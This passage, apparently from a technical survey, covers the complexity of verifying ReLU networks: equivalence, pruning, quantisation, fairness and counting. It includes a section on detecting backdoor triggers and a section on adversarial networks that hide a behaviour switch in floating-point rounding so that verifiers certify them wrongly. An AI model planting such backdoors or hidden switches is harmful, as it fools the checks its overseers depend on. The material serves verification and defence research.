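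The output of a construction like the violation gadget either reaches 1 or stays at 0. This gap does not grow with the formula, but the number of noisy weights does, so a fixed noise level would eventually overwhelm it. Soltanalian therefore starts from a stronger theorem by Håstad, which shows that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. His network uses four ReLU units per clause, and each satisfied clause adds exactly ⅓ to the output at a 0/1 input, however many of its literals are true. For m clauses, the maximum output is m/3 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 0.3m if every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses, so the gap grows with m.

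A threshold halfway between these values leaves a margin of m/60, or about 0.017m, on each side. By the proof's bounds, the noise shifts the output by at most about 0.009m on average. Both quantities grow in proportion to m, so the margin stays larger than the typical shift. The probability that noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8), which is below 0.04% for 64 clauses.

Soltanalian compared the two kinds of gap numerically by joining up to 128 small networks and measuring how much noise his bound could tolerate in half of the trials. The tolerated noise stayed near 0.0011 when every small network contributed to the gap, but fell from about 0.0012 to 0.0000085 when only one did. The experiment illustrates the proof but is not evidence about trained networks.

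The theorem concerns a bound on the output, but a short derivation extends it to ε-equivalence with the zero network on the same box. Before the noise, the output is never below −m/6, so it can differ from zero by more than 19m/60, the threshold in the proof, only by being too large. Exact equivalence matters little here because independent noise makes almost any two networks differ.

The result comes from a single-author technical report, and Soltanalian says he made substantial use of language models to explore the proof and draft the text. He checked the formula for the maximum on 18 random instances with an independent solver. He also notes that reductions from graph cuts can prove the same kind of result, so the conclusion depends less on his particular network.

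Wurm contrasts Soltanalian's result with his own on uncertain weights. In Soltanalian's model, noise changes the weights once and the verifier then receives the changed weights, whereas Wurm's verifier must account for every combination of weights within a tolerance.

The other version of the objection is that training produces networks with helpful structure, such as wide margins or few units that switch on and off within the region of interest. Soltanalian's theorem does not contradict this, because it starts from an adversary's network. Only experiments can show how often training produces such structure.

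### Recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent network applies the same layer at each step of a sequence and carries a state vector from one step to the next. For sequences of a fixed length, writing out one copy of the layer per step gives an ordinary ReLU network, so equivalence on sequences of that length is in coNP if the length is polynomial in the size of the problem. This problem is also coNP-hard, because a recurrent network can simulate any feedforward network by computing one layer per step.

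Exact equivalence of recurrent networks is undecidable when sequence length is unlimited. Siegelmann and Sontag proved in the 1990s that recurrent networks with rational weights can simulate every Turing machine, using units that clamp their sums between 0 and 1. Two ReLU units can compute the same clamp. If one network outputs 1 when the simulated machine halts and 0 until then, and another always outputs 0, the two are equivalent exactly when the machine never halts, which no algorithm can decide in general. The proof requires states with unlimited precision. A network on a real computer has finitely many states, so equivalence is decidable, although the number of states is exponential in the number of bits that store them.

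In a transformer, the attention mechanism computes weighted averages over the positions in a text, with weights that depend on the input through products and exponentials. The network is therefore not piecewise linear, and the certificate from activation patterns no longer works for arbitrary real inputs. But a language model reads tokens from a finite vocabulary. For texts of a given length and ordinary computer arithmetic, a counterexample to equivalence is a text on which the two models differ, which can be checked by running each model once, so the problem is in coNP. For exact arithmetic on real-valued inputs, the problem is coNP-hard at least for transformers without layer normalisation, because with attention switched off, their ReLU layers can compute any ReLU network.

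## Checking a compressed network and searching for a smaller one

Engineers compress trained networks to make them faster or to fit them on small devices. Pruning removes units or weights, and quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits. Three questions can arise about the result:

- Does this compressed network match the original?
- Can an engineer delete these particular units without changing the function?
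- Does any smaller network compute the same function?

Checking whether a compressed network matches the original is the equivalence problem, which is coNP-complete in general, although Stargalla and colleagues showed that exact equivalence is in P for networks with one hidden layer. Checking whether given units can be deleted without changing the network's output is also an equivalence problem. Searching for a smaller network is a different kind of problem, because rejecting one candidate with an equivalence checker does not rule out the others.

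### Deleting given units

In 2024 Wurm proved that testing whether a given set of hidden units can be deleted from a network without changing its output is as hard as testing equivalence, since each problem can be translated into the other in linear time. To test whether the units can be deleted, one deletes them and checks whether the resulting network is equivalent to the original. To test whether two networks N₁ and N₂ are equivalent, one joins them through one further unit, which computes y = N₁(x) − N₂(x) and passes it to the output. Deleting this unit makes the output 0 everywhere, so the deletion changes nothing exactly when N₁ and N₂ are equivalent.

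For the exact-maximum and approximate-maximum networks from the first section, y is −0.07 at (0, 0), so the joined network needs the unit. This unit has no activation, so a pure ReLU network uses the pair ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y) instead, and the question is whether both can be removed.

It can also be hard to tell whether a single ReLU unit can be removed. The last unit of the violation gadget is 0 on every input exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so an engineer can delete it safely only in that case. If pruning is allowed to change the output by less than ε, the engineer has to check whether the pruned and original networks are ε-equivalent.

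### Why testing units one at a time is not enough

Wurm shows that a network can be larger than necessary even if deleting any of its units would change the function it computes. The example is ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which computes x with two hidden units. Deleting one unit leaves ReLU(x) or −ReLU(−x), and deleting both leaves 0. A network with no hidden units also computes x, by passing the input to the output with weight 1. This smaller network is not part of the larger one, so no sequence of deletions produces it.

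In another of his examples, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), removing either unit alone changes the function, but removing both does not. A pruning tool that tests one unit at a time would therefore keep both. More generally, if any number of units all compute ReLU(x) and have whole numbers as outgoing weights, a set of them is deletable exactly when its weights add up to 0. With the weights 3, 5, 6 and −11, the units with weights 5, 6 and −11 can be deleted together. Deciding whether such a set exists is a version of the subset sum problem, so deciding whether a network has any deletable set is NP-hard even with one hidden layer.

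For deeper networks, Wurm shows that this problem is in Σ₂ᴾ, because it has the form "there is a set of units such that, for all inputs, deleting the set leaves the output unchanged". He also sketches a reduction from equivalence, which appears to find units that are always 0 by testing parts of the network for deletable sets. But a part can contain a deletable set, such as the cancelling pair above, even if none of the part's units is always 0.

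Giving every hidden unit its own output repairs the lower bound. Deleting a unit then changes that unit's output, unless the unit was 0 on every input. In a violation gadget built from three-literal clauses, only the last unit can be 0 on every input, and this happens exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Deciding whether a deep network has a deletable set is therefore coNP-hard as well as NP-hard.

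### Whether any smaller network exists

A network is minimal if, for every smaller network, there is an input on which the two differ. This "for all ... there is ..." form puts minimality in Π₂ᴾ. To show that a network is not minimal, one guesses a smaller network and proves that the two are equivalent, and deciding equivalence is in coNP. Wurm left open whether minimality is Π₂ᴾ-complete for networks in general.

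The upper bound also assumes that the smaller network's weights are short enough to write in polynomial time, because guessing a network means writing down its weights. A smaller network might exist only with longer weights. In 2026 Wurm acknowledged that his bound implicitly limits the length of the weights and that nobody knows how to remove this limit. Treating the weights as unknown real numbers would not help, because the constraints would be nonlinear, as they are when the weights are uncertain.

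A lower bound is easier to prove if the instance includes a limit s on the number of hidden units. For s = 0, the problem is to decide whether the function is affine. The violation gadget is affine only if it is 0 everywhere, so the problem is coNP-hard.

With one hidden layer, searching for a smaller network is harder than comparing two networks, unless P = NP. Suppose a function of one input bends at k points, where its slope rises by the whole numbers c₁, …, cₖ. The network needs at least one hidden unit per bend. Each unit is active either to the right of its bend or to the left. Far to the left, only the units of the second kind are active, and their combined slope is minus the sum of their cᵢ. So k units are enough exactly when some of the cᵢ add up to the negative of the function's slope there, and deciding whether they do is again the subset sum problem.

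For example, suppose the slope rises by 3, 5 and 6 at three bends. Three units can produce a slope of −8 on the far left, because 3 + 5 = 8, but they cannot produce −7. A fourth unit makes any slope on the far left possible, because one bend can be split between a left-facing and a right-facing unit. For a function with k bends, the smallest network with one hidden layer therefore has either k or k + 1 units, and deciding which is NP-hard.

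| Question | One hidden layer | Deeper networks |
|---|---|---|
| Do two given networks match exactly? | in P | coNP-complete |
| Can these units go? | in P | coNP-complete |
| Can any set of units go? | NP-complete | in Σ₂ᴾ; NP-hard and coNP-hard |
| Is there an equivalent network with at most s hidden units? | NP-complete for one input | in Σ₂ᴾ if the weights are short; coNP-hard |

In the last row, the smaller network in the one-hidden-layer column must also have one hidden layer. The lower bounds in the last two rows follow from the derivations above.

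One can also search for a network with fewer layers instead of fewer units. Froese and colleagues proved that deciding whether one hidden layer can replace two is hard even with few inputs. The lower bound on the running time is the same as for deciding whether a network with two hidden layers outputs 0 on every input.

### The comparison with logical formulas

Logicians have studied the same three questions for formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF). The formula (a ∧ b) ∨ (a ∧ ¬b) ∨ (¬a ∧ b) is true unless a and b are both false. Deleting any of its three "and" terms changes its meaning, but the shorter formula a ∨ b is equivalent to it. Umans proved in 1998 that deciding whether a DNF formula has an equivalent one below a given size is Σ₂ᴾ-complete.

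Wurm suggests adapting that proof to a closely related problem about networks, but nobody has done so for minimality. A hardness proof would have to exclude every smaller network, whatever its shape and weights. A DNF formula has a fixed two-level form, whereas a network can reuse intermediate results and its weights can take infinitely many values.

Myrisiotis (2026), in *The Complexity of ReLU Network Synthesis from a Parameter Multiset*, studies a version in which the candidate's weights and biases must come from a given list. The solver chooses how to connect the units and where to put the numbers, and each entry in the list can appear only once. This limits the search to finitely many networks but also changes the problem. The list 1, 1 is enough to build ReLU(x) but not the equivalent ½·ReLU(2x). Counting the output unit, Myrisiotis obtains these results:

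| What the new network must do | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Match a Boolean circuit on all 0/1 inputs | Σ₂ᴾ-complete, even with four units |
| Match a ReLU network on all real inputs | in DP for any fixed number of units; DP-complete for three |
| Stay within 1 of a ReLU network on the unit cube | Σ₂ᴾ-complete, even with no hidden units |

DP contains the problems that require both an NP condition and a coNP condition to hold. Exact matching falls into this lower class because, for a fixed number of units, a list of polynomially many test inputs distinguishes any two candidates that compute different functions. The NP condition is that some candidate agrees with the target on the whole list. The coNP condition is that no such candidate differs from the target on any other input. All candidates that agree with the target on the list compute the same function, so the two conditions can be checked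 separately and the quantifiers no longer have to alternate.

This argument fails when the number of units grows with the input, and the exact complexity class is then open. A tolerance removes the advantage because many different functions can lie within the tolerance of the target, so agreement on a short list no longer determines the candidate's function. A tolerance similarly makes equivalence with one hidden layer harder to check.

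*NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Lee, 2026) allows any weights but measures the total error over all real inputs, as the integral of |f(x) − h(x)|ᵖ for a fixed p ≥ 1. It proves that finding the smallest number of hidden units that achieves a given error is NP-hard, even with one input. The proof turns a formula into a target function that needs no hidden units if the formula is unsatisfiable, because the target is then close enough to 0, and at least d + 2 hidden units if it is satisfiable, where d is the number of inputs.

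The units in Lee's construction compute functions that are 1 on a bounded region and fall to 0 around it. On an interval from α to β, such a function is

ReLU(1 − (ReLU(α − x) + ReLU(x − β))/r),

where r is the width of the slope on each side. It needs one unit per side of the region and one to combine them. A bounded region in d dimensions has at least d + 1 sides, which gives d + 2 units.

### Networks that are nearly compressible

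*Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (2023) studies networks with one hidden layer and the activation tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. It calls such a network losslessly compressible if one with fewer units computes the identical function. By a theorem that Sussmann proved in 1992, this happens only in three cases:

- A unit has outgoing weight 0.
- A unit has only zeros as incoming weights, so its value is constant.
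- Two units have the same incoming weights and bias, or the same ones with all signs reversed.

Exact compressibility is easy to detect because a program can check all three cases by reading and comparing the weights. The third case also covers reversed signs: since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), one unit with an adjusted outgoing weight can replace the two. Unlike ReLU units, tanh units with different bends cannot cancel in more complicated ways.

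Trained weights are almost never exactly equal, so the paper studies the problem of deciding whether small changes to the weights could make the network compressible to a given size. This problem is NP-complete. Suppose three units have equal biases and incoming weights of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, and each number may change by at most 0.1. The first two weights can both be changed to 1.1, or the last two to 1.3, but all three cannot be made equal. With many units and several weights each, it is hard to choose which units to merge so that the fewest remain, but proposed new weights are easy to check.

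Networks with nearby weights compute similar functions, so if a network is close to a compressible one, a smaller network can approximate it. A test based on nearby weights can miss some opportunities for compression, because a smaller network with quite different weights may also approximate the original.

### Quantised networks

Quantisation often keeps the number of units the same but changes the arithmetic. A fixed-point format with f fractional bits can represent only multiples of 1/2ᶠ within a certain range. A floating-point format stores a number as leading digits and an exponent, so the gaps between representable numbers grow with the numbers' magnitude.

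Rounding the weights and rounding the calculations have different effects. On the input (9, 0), the approximate-maximum network from the first section gives 9.775. Rounding its weights and biases to the nearest eighth gives 9.969, and also rounding every intermediate result to an eighth gives 10. If only the weights are rounded, both versions are ReLU networks and an ordinary equivalence checker can compare them. Rounding the calculations turns the compressed network into a step function, so the linear programs from the earlier proofs no longer describe it.

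*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proved that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard if the condition on the output can refer to individual bits, and concluded that it is harder than verifying networks over the real numbers. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, object that this was only a lower bound and that the conditions were more expressive than the usual linear ones. "The last bit of the output is 1", for instance, is a condition on bits that linear inequalities joined by "and" cannot express. They classify the reachability problem, which asks whether some permitted input leads to a bad output:

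| Network and number format | Linear conditions | Conditions on bits |
|---|---|---|
| Weights already in the format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Rational weights, fixed-point format given separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Rational weights, floating-point format with constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Rational weights, any floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard and in NEXPTIME |

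NEXPTIME contains the problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that can be checked in exponential time. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the rise from NP to PSPACE to the richer conditions. But the first row of their table stays NP-complete, so these conditions are not enough on their own. The rise also requires that the instance specify the format only by its width, written as a number. A width of 1,000,000 takes seven digits to write, but an input in that format has a million bits. A certificate that spells out the input can therefore be exponentially longer than the instance.

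For fixed-point formats, an algorithm can process the input one bit at a time, starting with the least significant, as in addition by hand. It then doesn't have to store the whole input, only the carries, a position counter and some information about rounding, which take polynomial space. Floating-point addition first shifts one number to align it with the other. This shift is bounded if the exponent width is constant, but otherwise the method may have to store exponentially many bits. It is not known whether the general problem is in PSPACE.

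The proof for the first row is simple because a bad input has few bits and a checker can run the network on it. The entries for linear conditions in the other rows are less certain. Their proof assumes that rounding the network takes polynomial time, but writing 1/3 in a format with exponentially many bits takes longer. It also relies on a bound for solutions of linear programs, but linear programs describe exact arithmetic, not rounded arithmetic.

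Alsmann and colleagues do not cover equivalence between a quantised network and its original, but the same certificate idea gives an upper bound for formats whose width is polynomial in the size of the instance. A counterexample to ε-equivalence or top-1 equivalence is an input on which the networks differ too much, and a checker can verify it by running each network in its own arithmetic. Both problems are therefore in coNP on the inputs that the format can represent, even if the original uses exact rational arithmetic. This derivation does not extend to formats of exponential width.

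### Proofs over the reals and deployed arithmetic

Most verification tools prove statements about a network with exact real arithmetic, but the deployed network usually runs in floating point. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that such a proof may fail for the deployed network even if the tool handles its own rounding errors correctly. They give two examples of why:

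- In double precision with rounding down, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.
- 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision.

The order matters in practice because parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order on each run. Interval arithmetic, which many verifiers use, rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up so that the exact result lies between them. If a verifier adds 2⁵³, −2⁵³ and 1 in that order, it gets an interval containing only 1. A device that adds 2⁵³ and 1 first, then −2⁵³, gets 0, which lies outside the interval.

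Floating-point rounding can make two networks that are equivalent over the reals behave very differently. Let s be the result of computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, and let h be a network whose output stays between 0 and 10 on the region of interest. Suppose we add ReLU(h(x) − 10s) to the output of a network N. Over the reals, s = 1 and the added term is 0, so a verifier that uses real arithmetic would correctly accept the new network as equivalent to N. In single precision, s = 0 and the new network outputs N(x) + h(x). Tests on a double-precision machine would also miss the difference, because s = 1 there.

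Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks. Running a verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, because it would still analyse a different function from the one the device computes. Because the networks are adversarial, the experiments show that an attacker can exploit this difference, but not how often it matters for networks that nobody has manipulated.

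One remedy is to bound the rounding error for every possible order of additions. If this error is at most η for each of two networks, a proof of (ε − 2η)-equivalence over the reals guarantees ε-equivalence on the device. For the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ in single precision, a standard error bound is about 4, which is large enough to reveal the hidden switch. However, such bounds can also be too large for harmless networks. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative, because its rounding error is easier to bound. If no result overflows, fixed-point addition is also exact, so the order of additions makes no difference.

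Alsmann and colleagues conclude that sound tools for quantised networks are feasible without asymptotic overhead, while Szász and colleagues argue that verifying the deployed network takes significantly more computation. Both can be right, because problems in the same complexity class can have different running times. A counterexample for a floating-point network can consist of an input and the order of the additions, and a checker can replay the calculation quickly. But a search for a counterexample cannot treat the network as affine even after fixing which units are on, because rounding adds jumps at every operation.

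## Properties that need alternating quantifiers or counting

Suppose a bank promises that its credit scores do not reveal an applicant's group. Exact non-interference would guarantee this, but a trained network usually violates it by a tiny, harmless margin. Wurm therefore proposes a tolerant condition called output indistinguishability. For two populations A and B, every output of the network on A must lie within δ of some output on B, and vice versa.

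The blind score from the section on fairness, income divided by 10, satisfies the condition for δ = 0.2 but not for δ = 0.1. Incomes run from 2 to 10 in group 0 and from 0 to 8 in group 1, so scores run from 0.2 to 1 in group 0 and from 0 to 0.8 in group 1. Every score is within 0.2 of a score in the other group, but a score of 1 in group 0 has none within 0.1.

That applicant alone does not prove the failure, because a checker must also confirm that no one in group 1 scores 0.9 or more, which is itself a coNP-complete question for ReLU networks. The property has the form "for all x in A there is x′ in B", so Sontag's theorem puts it in Π₂ᴾ. The simpler condition from the section on equivalence, that each applicant's score stay within ε when only the group changes, is in coNP because it fixes the partner in advance. That condition is easier to check even though it is stronger. The score from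 the section on fairness that falls with income in group 1 violates it, but both groups have the same range of scores, so the groups are indistinguishable even for δ = 0.

Wurm writes that under this condition no adversary who sees only the output can separate the populations by more than δ. This holds for the set of possible outputs, but not for their frequencies. If a bank refuses 90% of applicants in group 1 and 10% in group 0, both groups have the same two possible outcomes, but a refusal is strong evidence that the applicant is in group 1.

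### When every input is vulnerable

Wurm calls a classifier universally vulnerable on a region if every input there has a perturbation of size at most ε that changes its class. An evaluation that finds an adversarial example near every test image suggests that the classifier has this property. Deciding whether it does is also in Π₂ᴾ. Refuting universal vulnerability takes one input and a proof that the classifier is locally robust there. A verifier can supply the proof for a given input, but someone must first find a robust input.

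### Hidden triggers

A backdoor's trigger is a small patch that makes the network output the attacker's chosen class. Wurm proves that detecting such a trigger in a ReLU network is Σ₂ᴾ-complete if the patch's position is known and its values come from a finite list. This is the only problem in his paper that he proves complete for a class at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

The reduction starts from a formula with m clauses and two groups of variables, u and v. The problem is to decide whether some setting of u makes the formula false for every setting of v. The network counts satisfied clauses as the violation gadget does before its threshold. This count is the score of the harmless class, and the attacker's class has the constant score m − ½, so the network outputs the attacker's class exactly when some clause is unsatisfied. The patch covers the inputs for u. It therefore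 forces the attacker's class on every image exactly when its setting of u makes the formula false for every setting of v.

For the clauses u ∨ v and u ∨ ¬v, the attacker's class scores 1.5. The patch u = 0 leaves the clauses v and ¬v, whose values sum to at most 1, so the attacker's class always wins. The patch u = 1 satisfies both clauses, so the harmless class wins with a score of 2.

A robustness verifier can test one given trigger, since checking whether it works on all images is a coNP problem. If polynomially many such queries were always enough to decide whether a trigger exists, the problem would be in Pᴺᴾ, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with a subroutine for NP. The polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to that class, which few complexity theorists expect.

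The result depends on the patch growing with the size of the problem. If the patch has a fixed number of pixels and their possible values are listed explicitly, there are only polynomially many triggers. Listing one image on which each trigger fails then proves that no trigger works, so the problem is in coNP. This helps little in practice, because a patch of 3 × 3 grey pixels with 256 levels each allows about 5 × 10²¹ triggers.

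### Triggers with values between 0 and 1

Wurm's reduction fails if the patch can take any real values. At u = ½, the literals u and ¬u both equal 0, so the attacker can leave a variable undecided. For example, the formula u ∨ ¬u ∨ u is true for both settings of u, so no patch of zeros and ones works, but u = ½ brings the count down to 0 and forces the attacker's class. Wurm leaves the hardness of the real-valued problem open. He conjectures that output indistinguishability is Π₂ᴾ-complete, but sees the same obstacle to proving it, because the inner existential quantifier ranges over a continuum. He also gives only the upper bound for universal vulnerability.

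A penalty for undecided values appears to remove the obstacle. Let

d(u) = ReLU(u) − 2·ReLU(u − ½) + ReLU(u − 1),

which is the distance from u to the nearer of 0 and 1 inside the unit interval and 0 outside it. Compared with rounding u to 0 or 1, an undecided value lowers each literal of that variable by at most 2d(u). If the variable occurs r times in the formula, the count drops by at most 2r·d(u). Adding this amount to the harmless score for each patch variable cancels the attacker's gain and changes nothing for patches of zeros and ones. In the example above, r is 3 and the penalty at u = ½ is 3, so the harmless class wins. Real-valued trigger detection is then Σ₂ᴾ-complete as well.

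The same penalty helps show that output indistinguishability is Π₂ᴾ-hard, by a reduction from the Π₂ᴾ-complete problem of deciding whether every setting of u has a setting of v that makes the formula true. Let F(u, v) = ReLU(count + penalty − (m − 1)). If some setting of v makes the formula true for the rounded u, then F(u, v) is at least 1 for that v. If u consists of zeros and ones and no setting of v makes the formula true, then F(u, v) is 0 for every v. The network takes u, v, a number w between 0 and 1, and the group s, and it outputs u and the smaller of w and F(u, v) + s. In group 1 every pair (u, w) is a possible output, while in group 0 the second number cannot exceed F(u, v). The two groups therefore have the same set of possible outputs exactly when every setting of u has a setting of v that makes the formula true.

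For universal vulnerability, the construction adds an input t and lets the class change only if F(u, v) and 2t both exceed ½. The region fixes t at 0 and every v-input at ½, and lets each u-input range from −1 to 2. Perturbations of up to ½ are allowed, so they can set t to ½ and the v-inputs to any combination of zeros and ones. If some setting of u has no v that makes F(u, v) exceed ½, the input with 2 for each true variable and −1 for each false one is robust, because these perturbations affect neither the literals of u nor the penalty. Otherwise, every input in the region is vulnerable.

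These three arguments are derivations and not published theorems. If they hold, neither output indistinguishability nor universal vulnerability is in coNP unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, so both are harder than local robustness.

Tools that reconstruct triggers by gradient methods search over real values. Wurm suggests that undecided values could explain why these tools report triggers that nobody planted. Nobody has tested this on trained networks. Because a real pixel can be mid-grey, the explanation applies only where patches are limited to a few extreme values.

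### Counting violations

All the properties so far have yes-or-no answers. A single counterexample does not show whether a network fails on one input in a billion or on most inputs. Counting questions belong to the class #P, where the task is to count the short proofs of a "yes" answer to an NP question, such as the assignments that satisfy a formula. By Toda's theorem, mentioned earlier in the discussion of Bayesian networks, counting is at least as hard as every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, including trigger detection.

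*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) proves that counting the inputs that violate a safety property is #P-complete. The paper restricts the inputs to a finite grid because a region of real inputs usually contains either no violations or infinitely many. In its example, two inputs ranging from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 give 10,201 grid points, and the network violates the property at 8,951 of them (87.7%).

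Their proof builds on the 2017 reduction by Katz and colleagues. The violation gadget also gives the lower bound, and it extends the bound to comparisons of two runs. On inputs of 0 and 1, the gadget g differs from the zero network exactly at the satisfying assignments. At exactly the same assignments z, the output of the network ReLU(g(z) − t) decreases when t rises from 0 to 1. Counting violations of equivalence or monotonicity on such a grid is therefore also #P-complete, and the second run again does not change the complexity class. Wurm lists the counting versions of his problems as unstudied and expects this result for ReLU networks.

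The exact algorithm of Marzari and colleagues repeatedly halves the input region until each part contains either only violations or none. It took three to four hours for networks with two inputs and 64 hidden units, and did not finish within 24 hours with five inputs. Their randomised method took between 34 minutes and five hours to produce intervals for the violation rate that were 2.4 to 4.8 percentage points wide, with at least 99% confidence. Plain sampling does better, because about 26,500 random inputs give an interval two percentage points wide with the same confidence, for any network and any number of inputs. But sampling cannot distinguish a rate of zero from a rate of one in a billion, and certification often depends on that difference.

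### Group fairness

Demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates in different groups, is also a statement about proportions. A common version requires the approval rate of the disadvantaged group to be at least 0.8 times that of the advantaged group. If the rates are 30% and 40%, the ratio is 0.75 and the classifier fails, but no single applicant or pair of applicants can prove the failure.

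*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) concludes that probabilistic verification is #P-hard in general, because counting violations is the special case with uniformly distributed inputs. This does not show that parity itself is hard, but a short derivation does. Let all features be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let a classifier approve everyone in group 0 but only the satisfying assignments of a formula in group 1. The ratio of approval rates is then the share of assignments that satisfy the formula. Checking whether this ratio reaches a threshold, and choosing the thresholds by binary search, gives the exact number of satisfying assignments. For 10 variables, 11 checks are enough.

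The algorithm of Boetius and colleagues divides the input space into boxes and bounds the network's output on each. If these bounds settle the decision for a whole box, the algorithm adds the box's probability to a lower bound on the probability of approval or refusal. Otherwise, it splits the box. The probability bounds are certain to hold, unlike a confidence interval from sampling. But if the true ratio equals the threshold exactly, the bounds can keep tightening forever without showing whether the ratio meets the threshold.

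They tested parity between the sexes on networks that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, with a distribution of people fitted to US census data. With ten hidden units and up to seven input variables, the algorithm finished in under 30 minutes. With eight variables, which allow 2.4 billion combinations of values, it exceeded the one-hour limit. With four variables, increasing the hidden units to as many as 10,000 had little effect on the running time, though the larger networks were no better at the task and may have had decision boundaries as simple as those of the smaller ones.

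### Explanations of one decision and of all decisions

Checking a property for all inputs is sometimes easier than checking it for one input. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, study explanations of classifiers with binary features. A set of features is sufficient for the decision on an input if keeping their values guarantees the same decision, whatever values the other features take. The set is globally sufficient if this holds for every input, which is non-interference with these features as the public ones. A feature is necessary if every sufficient set contains it, and redundant if no minimal sufficient set does. It is globally necessary or globally redundant if the same condition holds for every input.

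Each cell gives the local complexity first and the global one second:

| Question | Linear models | Decision trees | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set sufficient? | P / coNP-complete | P / P | coNP-complete / coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | P / coNP-complete | NP-complete / P | Σ₂ᴾ-complete / coNP-complete |
| Is this feature redundant? | coNP-complete / coNP-complete | coNP-complete / P | Π₂ᴾ-complete / coNP-complete |
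| Is this feature necessary? | P / P | P / P | P / coNP-complete |
| What share of completions keeps the decision? | #P-complete / #P-complete | P / P | #P-complete / #P-complete |

For linear models, the local question is easier because each feature adds a known amount to the score. To test a set of features, one gives every other feature its least favourable value and computes the score. The global question has no fixed input and contains the subset sum problem.

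Finding a smallest sufficient set of features is easier globally than locally for trees and networks, because there is only one minimal set globally. If changing a feature on its own can change the decision, every globally sufficient set must contain that feature. Together, these features are also sufficient, so one query per feature finds the set. To prove that no set of k features is sufficient, it is enough to give k + 1 of these features, each with an input where changing only that feature changes the decision.

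A single decision can have exponentially many minimal sufficient sets. For example, suppose a classifier outputs 1 if at least 10 of its 20 features are 1, and all 20 are 1 in the given input. Any 10 features are then sufficient for the decision, which gives 184,756 minimal sets, while the only globally sufficient set contains all 20 features. For a network, a search for the smallest local set has to consider many candidates, and testing each one is already coNP-complete.

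A yes-or-no attribute such as sex is globally redundant exactly when changing it, with all other features fixed, never changes a decision. This is the pairwise fairness test, and it is coNP-complete for a ReLU network. Deciding whether the attribute is redundant for one applicant is Π₂ᴾ-complete, so checking every applicant is, oddly, in a lower complexity class than checking one.

The uniqueness argument assumes that every combination of features is possible. Cooper and Bousdira give an example with separate features for "male" and "female", exactly one of which is 1. If a rule depends only on sex, either feature alone is sufficient for all its decisions, so there are two minimal sets and the argument for the lower complexity class no longer works.

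A problem can also combine search and counting. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) study whether some set of at most k features can be fixed so that a decision stays the same with probability at least δ when the other features are random. For Boolean circuits and ½ ≤ δ < 1, this problem is NPᴾᴾ-complete. The NP part comes from searching over feature sets, and the PP part from checking the probability. If an algorithm may either accept or reject sets whose probability is slightly below δ, it can estimate the probability by sampling instead of computing it exactly. Even then, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the size of the smallest set within a factor of d^(1−α), where d is the number of features and α is any positive constant.

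## Experiments with equivalence checkers

The hardness proofs use networks built from formulas, but engineers more often compare a trained network with a rounded, pruned or retrained copy. Unless P = NP, no tool can be fast on every pair of networks, but tools can exploit the similarity between a network and its copy. How much this helps depends on the method and the kind of equivalence.

### One optimisation problem for both networks

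*Verifying Equivalence Properties of Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Functions* (Kleine Büning, Kern and Sinz, 2020) encodes both networks as one mixed-integer linear program. The solver then searches for the input that most violates the equivalence property. For ε-equivalence, this is the input where the networks' outputs are furthest apart. The solution gives the size of the worst disagreement as well as whether the equivalence property holds.

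Each ReLU unit gets a switch s that is 0 or 1. If the unit's weighted sum z lies between −1 and 2, its value y satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ 2s and y ≤ z + 1 − s.

Setting s = 1 forces y = z, and setting s = 0 forces y = 0. A unit whose sum never changes sign needs no switch, so the tool first computes the tightest possible bounds on the sums.

The solver first lets the switches take fractional values. At z = 0, setting s = ⅓ allows y to be as large as ⅔, although its true value is 0. If both networks contain this unit, the relaxed program can set y to ⅔ in one copy and 0 in the other. The solver can remove this false difference only by trying the switch settings.

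Kleine Büning and colleagues tested the method on networks that recognise handwritten digits, which they compressed with two existing methods. According to Teuber and colleagues, it worked well on small instances, such as two networks with 64 inputs and 84 ReLU units in total. The method can also compute the largest region around a given input on which two networks are equivalent. For classifiers, Kleine Büning and colleagues introduced top-k equivalence, which requires the original network's class to be among the k highest outputs of the compressed network. If the original reads a digit as 4 and the compressed network ranks 9 first and 4 second, the two are top-2 equivalent at that input but not top-1 equivalent.

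### Bounding the difference directly

Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, avoid this false difference by pairing each unit with its counterpart in the other network and bounding the difference between them, layer by layer. They call this differential verification. Their paper compares the functions 2.1x and 2x for x between −1 and 1. Adding a ReLU unit and a second weight to each gives two small networks:

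f(x) = 3.1·ReLU(2.1x) and f′(x) = 3·ReLU(2x)

Bounding each network separately puts f between 0 and 6.51 and f′ between 0 and 6. From these two ranges alone, f − f′ could be anything from −6 to 6.51.

The direct method starts with the weighted sums, which differ by 0.1x and so by at most 0.1. ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the unit values y and y′ also differ by at most 0.1. In the next layer,

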